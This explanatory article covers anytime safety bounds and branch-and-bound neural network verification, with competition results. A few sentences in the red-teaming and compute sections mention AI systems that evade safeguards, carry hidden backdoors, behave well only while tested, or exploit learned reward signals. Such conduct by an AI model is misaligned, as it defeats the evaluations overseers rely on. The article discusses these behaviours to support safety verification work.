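# Safety bounds that tighten as more compute is spent

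## What is an anytime safety bound?

A safety bound is an upper limit on how dangerous a system can be. It might cap the chance that an aircraft controller issues a wrong command, or the chance that an AI system's action injures someone. Engineers obtain these bounds by mathematical proof, testing, or both, and the full calculation often takes far too long to finish. An *anytime* safety bound comes from a calculation that engineers can stop at any moment and still have a valid bound. The bound may be very loose after an hour of computing, but running the calculation for longer can only tighten it or leave it unchanged.

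The idea comes from AI planning, formal verification (proving that a program or neural network meets its specification) and the statistics of experiments without a fixed end. More recently, it has appeared in proposals for keeping powerful AI systems under control.

### Upper and lower bounds on risk

Suppose a cook wants to know what share of a crate of 1,000 eggs is bad. The cook checks them one at a time and finds 6 bad eggs among the first 300. The lower bound on the risk of a bad egg is then 0.6%, and the upper bound is 70.6%, because all 700 unchecked eggs might be bad too. The gap between the bounds is 70 percentage points, which is the share of eggs the cook hasn't checked. Each further check narrows the gap by 0.1 percentage points, because a bad egg raises the lower bound and a good egg lowers the upper bound.

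Before the first egg, the bounds stand at 0% and 100%. They are true, and they carry no information. Such a bound is *vacuous*.

A method is *sound* if its bounds are never wrong under its stated assumptions. The cook's method assumes that the cook can tell a bad egg from a good one. Tests of AI systems make the same assumption about the judge, meaning the classifier, rule or person that decides whether an output counts as a failure. A method is *complete* if it is certain to settle the question in finite time. The cook's method is complete because the two bounds meet after 1,000 eggs. Answering "between 0% and 100%" to every question is sound but not complete. Real tools face a milder form of this tradeoff. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) contrasts constraint solvers, which aim at exact bounds and run under a time limit, with approximate methods, which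 are faster but less precise.

Random sampling lets the cook establish a low bound by checking far fewer eggs, but the bound is no longer certain. If the cook draws 300 eggs at random and finds none bad, the certain upper bound is still 700 in 1,000. However, if the crate had held nine or more bad eggs, more than 95% of such draws would have included a bad egg. The cook can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 8 eggs are bad. Such a bound is statistically sound, meaning that it is wrong with at most a stated probability. It also requires the draw to be random, which the certain bound does not.

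### What the bound is a bound on

"Bounding risk" can mean bounding any of three quantities, and a bound on one does not generally hold for the others.

One is the worst case over a set of inputs. For the crate, this is whether any egg is bad. Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, study it for image classifiers. In their opening example, a network classifies a traffic sign as "go right or straight", but a slight change to the image, of size 0.88 in Euclidean distance, makes it answer "go left or straight". Such an altered input is an adversarial example, and they call the distance from the original image to the nearest one the maximum safe radius. The radius measures safety rather than risk, so the bounds swap roles. A large lower bound is the reassuring result, and finding an adversarial example lowers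 the upper bound.

Another quantity to bound is the probability of failure on inputs drawn from a known distribution. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) bounds such probabilities by splitting the problem into parts and bounding each one. More commonly, testers estimate the probability from trials, and the estimate can become wrong if the distribution changes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car that has driven a million miles safely. That record supports a claim about the failure rate in the same operating domain, but the claim may no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them. Applying a test result to real use therefore requires a *transport assumption*, which is that the failure rates measured in testing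 are upper bounds on those in deployment.

The last quantity is the probability that a single action causes harm, such as the probability that the egg a cook is about to put in a cake is bad, given everything the cook knows. Yoshua Bengio argues for bounding this probability in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. He describes ordinary safety tests as spot checks, which try to evaluate an AI system in general by testing it on special cases. He would rather compute a new upper bound on the probability of harm in each context while the system is running, and block any action whose bound is too high.

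A worst-case guarantee that no input in the set can fail is the strongest of these results, because it makes the failure probability zero under every distribution over that set. By contrast, an average failure rate of one in a million across all queries is compatible with failing every time on one rare query, and an attacker who knows that query will send it repeatedly. Bounds on single actions add up, so a thousand actions that each carry at most a one-in-a-million chance of harm together carry at most a one-in-a-thousand chance.

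### Proof lowers one bound, finding failures raises the other

Nobody can check every possible image or prompt, so useful upper bounds need arguments that cover many cases at once. Suppose a date stamp shows that one unopened tray of 400 eggs arrived this morning, and suppose eggs that fresh cannot be bad. The cook can clear the whole tray without cracking any, and the upper bound drops by 40 points. The soundness of the result now also depends on the stamp. Proofs about neural networks work the same way, except that the "tray" is a region containing infinitely many inputs.

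*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a survey, describes a procedure that estimates the largest output a network can produce over an interval of inputs. The procedure gets an upper bound from an approximation that covers the whole interval. It gets a lower bound by running the network on actual points, which in the survey's version are only the two ends of the interval and its centre. If the output is a danger score and the centre scores 7, the maximum is at least 7, but the three runs don't rule out a score of 50 at some other point.

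The same holds for red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make an AI system misbehave. A successful attack permanently raises the lower bound on risk, but a search that finds nothing leaves both bounds unchanged. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its public release. They also warn that someone could plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing its trigger, in which case extra red-teaming may achieve almost nothing. Bengio adds that an AI system might recognise a test and behave well until it ends.

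A test that finds no faults lowers the upper bound only when combined with some fact about how the testers chose their cases. If they tried every case, the result is a proof. If they drew cases at random from the distribution that matters, it is a statistical bound. If they followed hunches, the result may still be some evidence of safety, provided the team usually finds planted faults. The strength of that evidence depends on how closely the planted faults resemble real ones, which is very hard to know.

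### Where the word "anytime" comes from

Dean and Boddy coined the term "anytime algorithms" in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (1988). In their example, a robot must classify objects on a conveyor belt before they reach the end. The objects emerge from behind a partition at irregular intervals, and the time available to classify each one varies. Longer analysis of the camera image makes a correct classification more likely, but a program that returns nothing until it has run for ten seconds is useless when the robot has only nine. Dean and Boddy therefore wanted procedures that a scheduler can suspend and resume with negligible overhead, that return some answer whenever they stop, and whose answers improve with time in a well-behaved way. In *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (1996), Zilberstein surveyed the problem of deciding how much time to give each algorithm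 when one system contains several.

In planning, the robot's early answer is a best guess that may be wrong, but an early safety bound has to be true, though it may be loose. At time zero, the answer is a vacuous bound.

Wu and colleagues applied the term "anytime" to neural networks in this stricter sense. They run one search that lowers the upper bound on the safe radius and another that raises the lower bound, and the bounds approach each other for as long as the searches continue. The guarantee assumes that the change in the network's output is at most some fixed multiple of the change in its input.

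An anytime method can also use a verifier that is not itself anytime. Such a verifier returns only "safe" or "unsafe" for a given radius, and returns nothing if time runs out. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) puts a verifier of this kind inside a loop. The loop starts with an interval that contains the true safe radius and repeatedly runs the verifier on a radius inside it. A proof of safety raises the lower end of the interval, and a counterexample lowers the upper end. The loop stops when the interval is narrow enough or the time budget runs out, and in either case the user has certified lower and upper bounds on the safe radius.

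### Keeping the tightest bound

Suppose one method proves that a failure probability is at most 3%, and a second method, after a further week of computing, proves that it is at most 5%. The week was wasted, but no harm has come of it, since the 3% bound is still true. With certain bounds one can always keep the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound found so far. This is the *running best*, and by construction it never gets worse. (It does have a weakness. If one method in the pool has a bug that makes its numbers too low, its numbers will tend to win. An upper bound that falls below the lower bound is proof that something of the sort has happened.)

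The lowest of several 95% confidence bounds can hold with much less than 95% confidence. Suppose ten teams test the same system on separate random samples, and each computes a 95% upper bound on the system's failure rate. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. The lowest is too low if any of them is, and for independent samples the chance of that can reach 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Picking the lowest bound favors samples that happened to contain too few failures. One remedy is for each team to compute a 99.5% bound from the start. The ten error chances then sum to at most 5%, so the lowest bound holds with 95% confidence.

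A single team that repeatedly checks its own accumulating results has the same problem. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of a network's inner workings, notes that people often check such a test after 100, 500 or 1,000 trials and then decide whether to continue, and that intervals designed for a fixed number of trials lose their guarantee when used this way. The standard tool here is a *confidence sequence*, a series of confidence intervals that are all correct at once with a stated probability, however often one looks. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) point out in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* that, for a fixed quantity, this makes it valid to keep the tightest bounds so far by taking the overlap of all the intervals, which is never wider than the latest interval and has the same guarantee. They also warn that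 the overlap can shrink to nothing if the quantity drifts during the test. A developer who updates a model halfway through its evaluation could cause this, and would then do better to drop the early results than to keep the tightest bound from them.

### Why safety researchers want bounds that improve with compute

In most stories of AI catastrophe, the danger grows as systems gain computing power. A safety method that also improves with more compute might keep pace. The essay *The Sweet Lesson* argues that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute in general. Its title plays on Richard Sutton's "Bitter Lesson", the observation that general methods which exploit more computation tend to beat methods built on human expertise. Its examples include debates between AI assistants, which should become more trustworthy as they run longer, and Bengio's programme.

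But "improves with compute" is a loose standard. A commenter on the essay observes that training a model against a learned reward signal also meets it, because the measured reward keeps rising with more compute. Yet the true reward eventually falls as the model learns to exploit errors in the signal. A bound is more useful than a score because a bound's relation to the real risk has to hold at every stage.

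In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio asks whether enough computing power could help design a provably safe AI of human-level generality. He wants safety guarantees to "converge to an exact upper bound on risk" as compute and the efficiency of learning methods increase. He proposes a Bayesian system that weighs many theories of the world by how well they fit the data, and rejects an action if any plausible theory predicts serious harm from it.

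An estimate that converges to a correct bound gives a weaker guarantee than a bound that is sound whenever the computation stops. Dalrymple and colleagues count both as forms of guarantee, but they list a sound upper bound separately from an estimate of an upper bound that becomes right in the limit. An estimate of the second kind might be 1% today and 6% next month when the true risk is 5%. Applying the running-best rule to it would be a serious mistake, because the rule would keep the 1% forever. The more recent work in Bengio's programme leaves this problem open. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) train a predictor towards a target that the data and prior assumptions fix in advance, so more compute brings it closer without any new data. They leave corrections for finite compute outside the paper's scope, and propose to cover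 the remaining error with conservative margins and by having the system abstain when its uncertainty is large.

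## How does branch and bound improve a guarantee step by step?

Some neural network verifiers produce bounds that are sound at every point in the computation. The main technique behind them is *branch and bound*, which splits a problem into parts, bounds each part and combines the results. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) showed that several verifiers with quite different origins were special cases of this technique.

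### The question a verifier answers

Suppose a network classifies a photo as a stop sign. The *input region* might be every image whose pixels each differ from the photo's by at most 1% in brightness. The *safety margin* is the network's score for "stop sign" minus its highest score for any other label. If the margin is positive everywhere in the region, the network labels every image in it a stop sign. The verifier therefore has to determine whether the smallest margin is above zero. Bunel and colleagues explain that adding a few layers to the end of a network can turn any combination of linear inequalities on its outputs into a single number that must stay positive, so other requirements of this kind can be checked the same way.

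As with the safe radius, a guarantee requires a lower bound on the smallest margin, and running the network on single inputs can only give an upper bound.

The difficulty comes from the network's nonlinear units. The most common kind in this field is the *ReLU*, which outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise, so its graph is two straight lines joined at a kink. A network with thousands of ReLUs can have an enormous number of linear pieces, and the smallest margin could lie on any of them.

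### Interval arithmetic

The simplest lower bound comes from *interval arithmetic*, which replaces every number in the network with a range. For example, a network might have one input x between 0 and 1 and a margin of ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x). Its margin is then always (x+1) − x = 1.

Interval arithmetic gives only a loose bound. If x lies in [0, 1], then x+1 lies in [1, 2], and ReLU leaves both ranges unchanged. Subtracting the largest value in [0, 1] from the smallest in [1, 2] gives a lower bound of 1 − 1 = 0, although the true minimum is 1. This calculation uses x = 0 in one unit and x = 1 in the other, but x must have the same value in both.

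A narrower range makes such mismatches smaller. On a box from a to b, the lower bound is (a+1) − b, or 1 minus the box's width. Splitting a range of width 1 into two equal boxes gives a bound of 0.5 on each, four boxes give 0.75, and eight give 0.875. With n equal boxes the bound is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 but never reaches it.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound splits only where needed. The following loop is a version of the one in Bunel and colleagues, with one addition (the "max") that matters later. L and U are the lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin.

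```
U ← margin at any one input in the region
kept(region) ← lower_bound(region)
open ← {region}

repeat:
    L ← smallest kept bound among the open boxes
    if L > 0:        stop: "safe"
    if U ≤ 0:        stop: "unsafe", and show the input that gave U
    if time is up:   stop: "the smallest margin is between L and U"

    take one box B out of open
    split B into C1 and C2, which together cover B
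    for each C in {C1, C2}:
        kept(C) ← max(lower_bound(C), kept(B))
        U ← min(U, margin at some input in C)
        if kept(C) ≤ U:  put C into open
```

The last line discards any box whose lower bound is above U, because the smallest margin can't be in it. L has to be the minimum over the open boxes, not an average, because one bad box is enough to make the network unsafe.

In the example, L starts at 0, which does not prove that the margin is positive. One split raises L to 0.5, which does. To prove a margin of at least 0.8, the search needs more splits. Splitting the left half gives two quarters with a bound of 0.75 each, but L stays at 0.5 because the right half still has that bound. L rises to 0.75 only when the search splits the right half too. Of the next four splits, which turn four boxes into eight, the first three leave L unchanged and the fourth raises it to 0.875,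 enough to prove the 0.8 margin. As the search continues, the plateaus in L double in length and the increases halve in size, so a plateau is weak evidence that the search has stalled.

### Lines instead of ranges

Better bounds on each box can replace a great deal of splitting. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced a method called CROWN, which encloses each unit between two straight lines instead of in a range. This is a *relaxation*, a simpler problem that contains the real one, so a bound proved for it also holds for the real one. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, there are three cases:

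- If l ≥ 0, the unit is active and its output is exactly z.
- If u ≤ 0, the unit is inactive and its output is exactly 0.
- If l < 0 < u, the unit is *unstable*. Its output lies below the line u(z − l)/(u − l), which joins the two ends of the curve, and above the line αz, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

CROWN then works backwards from the margin. It replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with its lower line if the unit raises the margin, or its upper line if the unit reduces it. It writes the inputs of those units in terms of the previous layer, and repeats both steps until only the network's inputs remain. The result is a single linear function that never exceeds the margin, and a short formula gives its minimum over the input box. The same procedure gives l and u for each hidden unit, with that unit treated as the output.

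In the example, both units are active on [0, 1], so CROWN replaces them with x+1 and x. Subtracting gives exactly 1 without any split, because both units are expressed in terms of the same input and the x's cancel.

CROWN computed a certified bound for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core, while the exact solver Reluplex could take several hours on a network of 300 neurons.

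When a unit is unstable, the bound depends on the choice of α. For example, the margin ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1 equals |x|/2 + 0.1, so its minimum for x between −1 and 1 is 0.1. Replacing ReLU(x) with its lower bound αx gives (α − ½)x + 0.1, whose minimum is 0.1 − |α − ½|. This equals the true minimum of 0.1 when α is ½, but it falls to −0.4 when α is 0 or 1, which is too low to prove that the margin is positive.

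A real network has one such slope for every unstable unit. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tune all the slopes by gradient ascent, the kind of procedure used to train networks, in a method known as α-CROWN. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so tuning can stop after any number of steps, which makes the bound on each box anytime as well. Xu and colleagues also found that tuning can beat an exact linear-programming solver applied to the usual relaxation. The solver keeps l and u fixed, whereas changing the slopes in early layers also tightens l and u in later layers, which shrinks the relaxation.

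### Splitting on units, and the multipliers this needs

The loop above splits the input range. Bunel and colleagues do this by halving either the longest side of the box or the side expected to give the largest gain. This works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, and halving the range of each one once would create 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

The alternative is to split on an unstable ReLU, putting the inputs for which z ≥ 0 in one part and those for which z < 0 in the other. The unit is exactly linear in each part. The parts are no longer boxes, but the loop is the same. Splitting on all K unstable units gives at most 2^K parts, and the network is linear in each one. The search must therefore end if each of these parts gets an exact bound, though 2^K can be far too many parts to search in practice.

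Plain CROWN does not give exact bounds on these parts. Consider the margin ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1 again, now split on its only ReLU. In the part where x ≥ 0, the margin is x/2 + 0.1. CROWN minimises this over the original range from −1 to 1 and gets −0.4 at x = −1, which is outside the part. The other part also gets −0.4. No ReLU is left to split, so the bound stays at −0.4, although the true minimum is 0.1. In this toy case, one could fix the problem by cutting the input range at 0. But a hidden unit's input z combines many pixels, so the condition z ≥ 0 cuts the input region at an angle, and no box matches the resulting part.

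Xu and colleagues proved that branch and bound with such bounds alone is not complete, so they called the slower linear-programming solver when the search got stuck. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a faster method. In the part where z ≥ 0, it subtracts βz from the margin, for any β ≥ 0. Since βz is never negative there, subtracting it cannot raise the margin, and a lower bound on the reduced margin also holds for the original. In the example, the reduced margin is x/2 + 0.1 − βx. At β = 0 the bound is −0.4 as before, and at β = ½ the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.1. In the part where z < 0, the method adds βz instead.

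Gradient ascent tunes the β's together with the α's, and again every permitted value gives a valid bound. The multipliers also help detect parts that contain no inputs. Suppose a search over x from −2 to 1 splits on both x+1 and x, and reaches the part where x+1 < 0 and x ≥ 0. No number satisfies both conditions. Adding β(x+1) and subtracting βx raises the bound by β, which can be arbitrarily large. A bound that grows without limit shows that the part is empty, so the loop can drop it. Wang and colleagues proved that, with this check, their search is both sound and complete. It became the core of α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won the field's yearly competition.

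### Constraints that span several units

Even with the best α's and β's, the bound remains somewhat loose because each unit's pair of lines is separate from those of the other units. Let x₁ and x₂ both lie between −1 and 1, let y₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and y₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and let the margin be 2.5 − y₁ − y₂. The upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2, which sum to x₁ + 2. This sum can be as large as 3, so the lower bound on the margin is −0.5. Tuning α does not help because the calculation uses only the upper lines.

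The sum y₁ + y₂ never exceeds 2. If both units are active, the sum is 2x₁, and if only one is active, that unit's output is at most 2. The true minimum of the margin is therefore 0.5. The inequality y₁ + y₂ ≤ 2 is called a *cutting plane*. It holds for every real input and removes part of the relaxation that no real input reaches. A multiplier can enforce it just as β enforces a split. Adding γ(y₁ + y₂ − 2) with γ = 1 to the margin gives exactly 0.5.

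Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022) built multi-neuron constraints into the branch-and-bound loop in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*. Each part then takes longer to bound, but the search needs fewer parts. They found that this helped most on larger networks not trained with verification in mind. Those networks have many unstable units, so fixing one of them improves the bound only a little.

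Finding these constraints for every unit takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only a few units, which they pick with rules originally designed for choosing splits. On a set of digit-recognition problems, the verifier Marabou solved 49% more queries with this addition. They also proved that their bounds are never looser than the single-unit bounds they start from, because the method requires each new set of bounds to imply the old one.

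### Why the global bound never gets worse

The same idea, applied to splitting, gives branch and bound its most useful property for an anytime guarantee: L never falls.

Suppose the open boxes have valid kept bounds b₁, …, bₖ, and L is the smallest of them. The loop then replaces box j with two children.

1. Each child lies inside box j, so the smallest margin in the child is at least the smallest margin in box j, which is at least bⱼ. The parent's bound is therefore valid for the child.
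2. The child's kept bound is the larger of two valid bounds, bⱼ and the newly computed one. It is valid, and it is at least bⱼ.
3. In the list of bounds, bⱼ has given way to two numbers that are no smaller, and the other entries are unchanged. The minimum of the list cannot have fallen.
4. Discarding a box removes a number from the list, which cannot lower the minimum either. The new L is still valid because the smallest margin is at most U, while every discarded box has a bound above U.

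The argument also explains why L plateaus. L rises only after the search has split every box whose lower bound equals the minimum and all the resulting boxes have higher lower bounds.

All this depends on the "max" in the loop. Without it, L is still a valid bound but can get looser. For example, with α = ½, the margin ReLU(x) − x/2 + 0.1 has a bound of 0.1 before any split, which proves safety. If the search then splits the unit and has not yet tuned the β's, both children return −0.4. Without the max, L would drop to −0.4 and the proof would be lost.

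In real tools, the bound can drop after a split. With some older relaxations, a child's relaxed problem always lies inside its parent's, so the bound can't drop. α,β-CROWN tunes the slopes again for each part, so this nesting can fail. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* found that, across five networks, the bound never dropped along 72.3% to 98.8% of the paths from the original problem to a final part. At least 96.6% of the steps from parent to child kept or improved the bound. After 69% to 99.7% of the drops, depending on the network, the next split raised the bound above its level before the drop.

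Keeping the parent's bound when a child's bound is lower requires storing only one number per part. If the search instead let the children's bounds drop and reported the best L so far, it would have to split parts that the parent's bound had already settled, just to recover bounds it already had.

Because the rule keeps the best bound found so far, a rounding error that makes one box's bound slightly too high carries over to all of that box's descendants. The child boxes must also cover the whole parent, because an input that falls between them drops out of the proof without warning.

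### Choosing what to split

The bounds stay valid whichever unit is split, but a poor choice does little to tighten them. The best-informed rule, strong branching, tries every candidate and keeps the one that helps most, which is far too slow with thousands of units. Bunel and colleagues use a fast formula to estimate how much each split would raise the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching, uses that formula to select a few top candidates and then computes actual bounds for them.

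Lu and Kumar (2019), in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, trained a second neural network to imitate strong branching. This network cut both the number of parts and the running time by roughly half compared with the best hand-made rule, and it still worked when the networks being verified were larger than those used in training. The second network doesn't need to be verified itself, because it only affects where to split, and an ordinary sound method computes every bound.

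Some splits require much more recomputation than others, so the one with the largest estimated gain isn't always the best choice. Ferrari and colleagues therefore adjust each split's expected gain for the expected recomputation.

For units other than ReLUs, the search also has to choose where to split. A ReLU has a natural split point at its kink at 0, since both sides are then straight, but a sine curve is still curved on both sides of any split. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, choose the point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounding lines on the two sides. They compute these points in advance and store them in a table. On a small network built from sine units, adding their branch and bound raised the share of problems verified from 4% to 60%. The guarantee is slightly weaker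 than for ReLU networks. The bounds are still sound whenever the search stops, but the search is not certain to finish, because no finite number of splits makes a curve straight.

### Choosing which part to work on next

The proof that L never falls holds whichever box the loop picks. Any order gives valid bounds, but some orders give useful ones much sooner. The table compares two orders on the earlier example, ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) with interval arithmetic. The first always splits a box with the worst bound. The second splits the left half down to boxes of width one eighth before it splits the right half.

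| Splits so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, worst box first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| L, left half first | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Worst-first is the better choice for a user who may have to stop at any time, because it is never behind and is ahead after three and four splits. Always splitting the leftmost box, with no limit on how small the boxes could get, would leave L at 0.5 forever.

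Checking only whether the margin is at least 0.8 takes seven splits in either order. Every box wider than one eighth has a bound of 0.75 or less, so the search must eventually split it. The order makes little difference to the total work when the property is true and the splitting rule is fixed. It can matter enormously when the property is false, because a single counterexample ends the search.

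Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, exploit this with a tool called Oliva. Oliva ranks each unsolved part by how likely it is to contain a counterexample, based on how negative the part's lower bound is and how many splits produced the part. The number of splits matters because the relaxation accounts for less of a negative bound after many splits. One version always follows the ranking, while another sometimes picks a lower-ranked part at random, less often as the search goes on, in case the ranking is misleading. On 690 problems, Oliva was up to 25 times faster than existing tools on networks that read handwritten digits, and up to 80 times faster on networks that classify small colour photos. The gains were largest on problems where a counterexample existed.

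Searching for counterexamples and searching for proofs can pull in different directions. *Mining Verdict Boundaries* ran Oliva and α,β-CROWN on 500 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. Added up over the five networks, Oliva found 44 counterexamples and 284 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 7 counterexamples and 364 proofs. (The tools differ in more than their order of search, so the order need not explain the whole difference.)

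The same paper also proposes a way to speed up the proofs. Along a path of successive splits, the bound usually rises from negative to positive, crossing zero at the *verdict boundary*. The ordinary loop computes a bound at every step up to that point. The new method, BMiner, skips steps by fixing several units at once. One version doubles the length of its jumps until it reaches a part with a positive bound, then searches backwards for the crossing. This reduced running time by only about 4% on most of the networks. A better version estimates the crossing from how fast the bound has been rising, and reduced running time by 17% to 29% on average, depending on the network. On its worst problem, this version was 16.7% slower than α,β-CROWN, because it has to partly undo any jump that overshoots.

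BMiner can jump ahead without leaving gaps in the proof. If it fixes three units as active and proves that part safe, it still has to check the inputs for which any of the three is inactive, so it adds three more parts to the queue: one where the first unit is inactive, one where the first is active and the second is inactive, and one where only the third is inactive. Together with the solved part, these cover everything the jump skipped. A temporary drop in the bound can make BMiner jump to the wrong part, but this only wastes time, because a part counts as safe only when its own computed bound is positive.

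## How much tightness does extra compute buy in verification?

Branch and bound never loosens a bound, but it doesn't guarantee how soon the bound will tighten. In the worst case, tightening takes far too long to be practical. Verification tools can answer most questions about benchmark networks within minutes, but they still mostly can't handle language models.

### The worst case

A small neural network can encode 3-SAT, a hard logic problem that asks whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause of a formula. Each clause joins three terms with "or", such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the unit ReLU(x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if the assignment breaks this clause and 0 otherwise. Two more units per variable compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. If an input counts as "unsafe" when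 all these outputs sum to 0, the network has an unsafe input exactly when the formula has a solution. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas in a similar way, with a single hidden layer and at most 100 variables.

Verification is therefore NP-hard. A method that settled every verification question in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, could also solve 3-SAT and every other problem whose solutions are quick to check in polynomial time. Nobody has found such a method. But the result concerns the hardest networks, so we can infer little from it about how long a typical one takes to verify.

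The number of boxes needed also depends on the number of inputs. The network in the earlier interval-arithmetic example had one input, and n boxes left a gap of 1/n, so halving the gap took twice as many boxes. With d inputs, halving every side of every box in a regular grid multiplies the number of boxes by 2^d. The factor is 32 for the ACAS Xu networks, which use five measurements to advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, and about a billion for a sentence classifier with 30 inputs. Branch and bound does better than a regular grid only if it can leave most of the region in large boxes.

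Another option is to choose a region with fewer dimensions. One benchmark in the competition puts an image generator in front of the network that evaluates the image. The combined network has five inputs, one for the distance to the vehicle ahead and four for the surroundings, instead of one for every pixel. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce.

### Results from the yearly competition

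VNN-COMP compares verifiers on problems that each consist of a network, a property and a time limit. The time limits within one benchmark may total at most six hours, though two of the 24 benchmarks in the main track of 2026 went over, at 11.5 and 15 hours. The limits on the track's 3,373 problems average about 2.4 minutes. All tools run on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and running out of time earns nothing. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100.

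α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. It settled 3,164 problems, or about 94%. It had also won the year before under the same time limits, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Second place in 2026, with 2,279 points, went to Vibecheck, a verifier that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code wrote over two months under the direction of researchers at Stony Brook University. PyRAT and NeuralSAT followed with 1,814 and 1,726.

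Comparing SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, with α,β-CROWN gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. SuperSimple looks for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting anything. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not far behind α,β-CROWN's 1,182, but proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of branch and bound, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the problems that plain CROWN could already solve.

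The scores don't measure how tight a bound is if it fails to prove the property. A tool that has raised its lower bound on the margin from −10 to −0.01 when time runs out gets a zero, the same as a tool that crashed.

### What remains open after 1,000 seconds

Some properties can remain unresolved even with generous time limits, as a new benchmark in the 2026 competition shows. Konstantin Kaulen designed it using *certified training*, which teaches a network to classify well and to have tight bounds at the same time. He trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. He used these runs to select the 60 problems for the contest. Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 remained unresolved, at rates from 1.3% to 14.3% depending on the model. The unresolved runs alone used about 35 days of machine time.

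The results also bound the risk, measured as the share of images that are vulnerable. An image is vulnerable if the network misclassifies it or if some permitted change to its pixels leads to a misclassification. The share of images not certified is an upper bound on the vulnerable share. Subtracting the share that timed out gives a lower bound, so the gap between the two is the share left unresolved.

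| Images and largest pixel change | Network | Lower bound on vulnerable share | Upper bound | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 27.38% | 33.96% | 6.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 25.39% | 39.72% | 14.33 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 63.17% | 64.51% | 1.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 64.08% | 65.40% | 1.32 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 69.83% | 72.19% | 2.36 |
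| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 67.64% | 71.65% | 4.01 |

The ranges overlap in all three pairs, so 1,000 seconds per image is not enough to tell which network in each pair is less vulnerable. In the first pair, the wide network has an upper bound almost six points worse but could still be the less vulnerable of the two.

More time doesn't help if a problem is too large to fit in memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard tools for CROWN-style bounds must hold all the weights and relaxation coefficients on one GPU. They split this data across several GPUs by adapting techniques used to train large models.

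### A measured trade-off on a small transformer

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how a bound changes with the amount of computation used to obtain it. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each transformer has one layer with a single *attention head*, a component that sets how much each position in the input contributes to the output. They sought a lower bound on accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. One minus this bound is an upper bound on the failure probability when all inputs are equally likely.

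The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, which averages 0.9992. Proofs that use less compute depend on *mechanistic interpretability*, which means reverse engineering a trained network's weights. Gross and colleagues found that the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number that is one smaller, and copies whatever it attends to.

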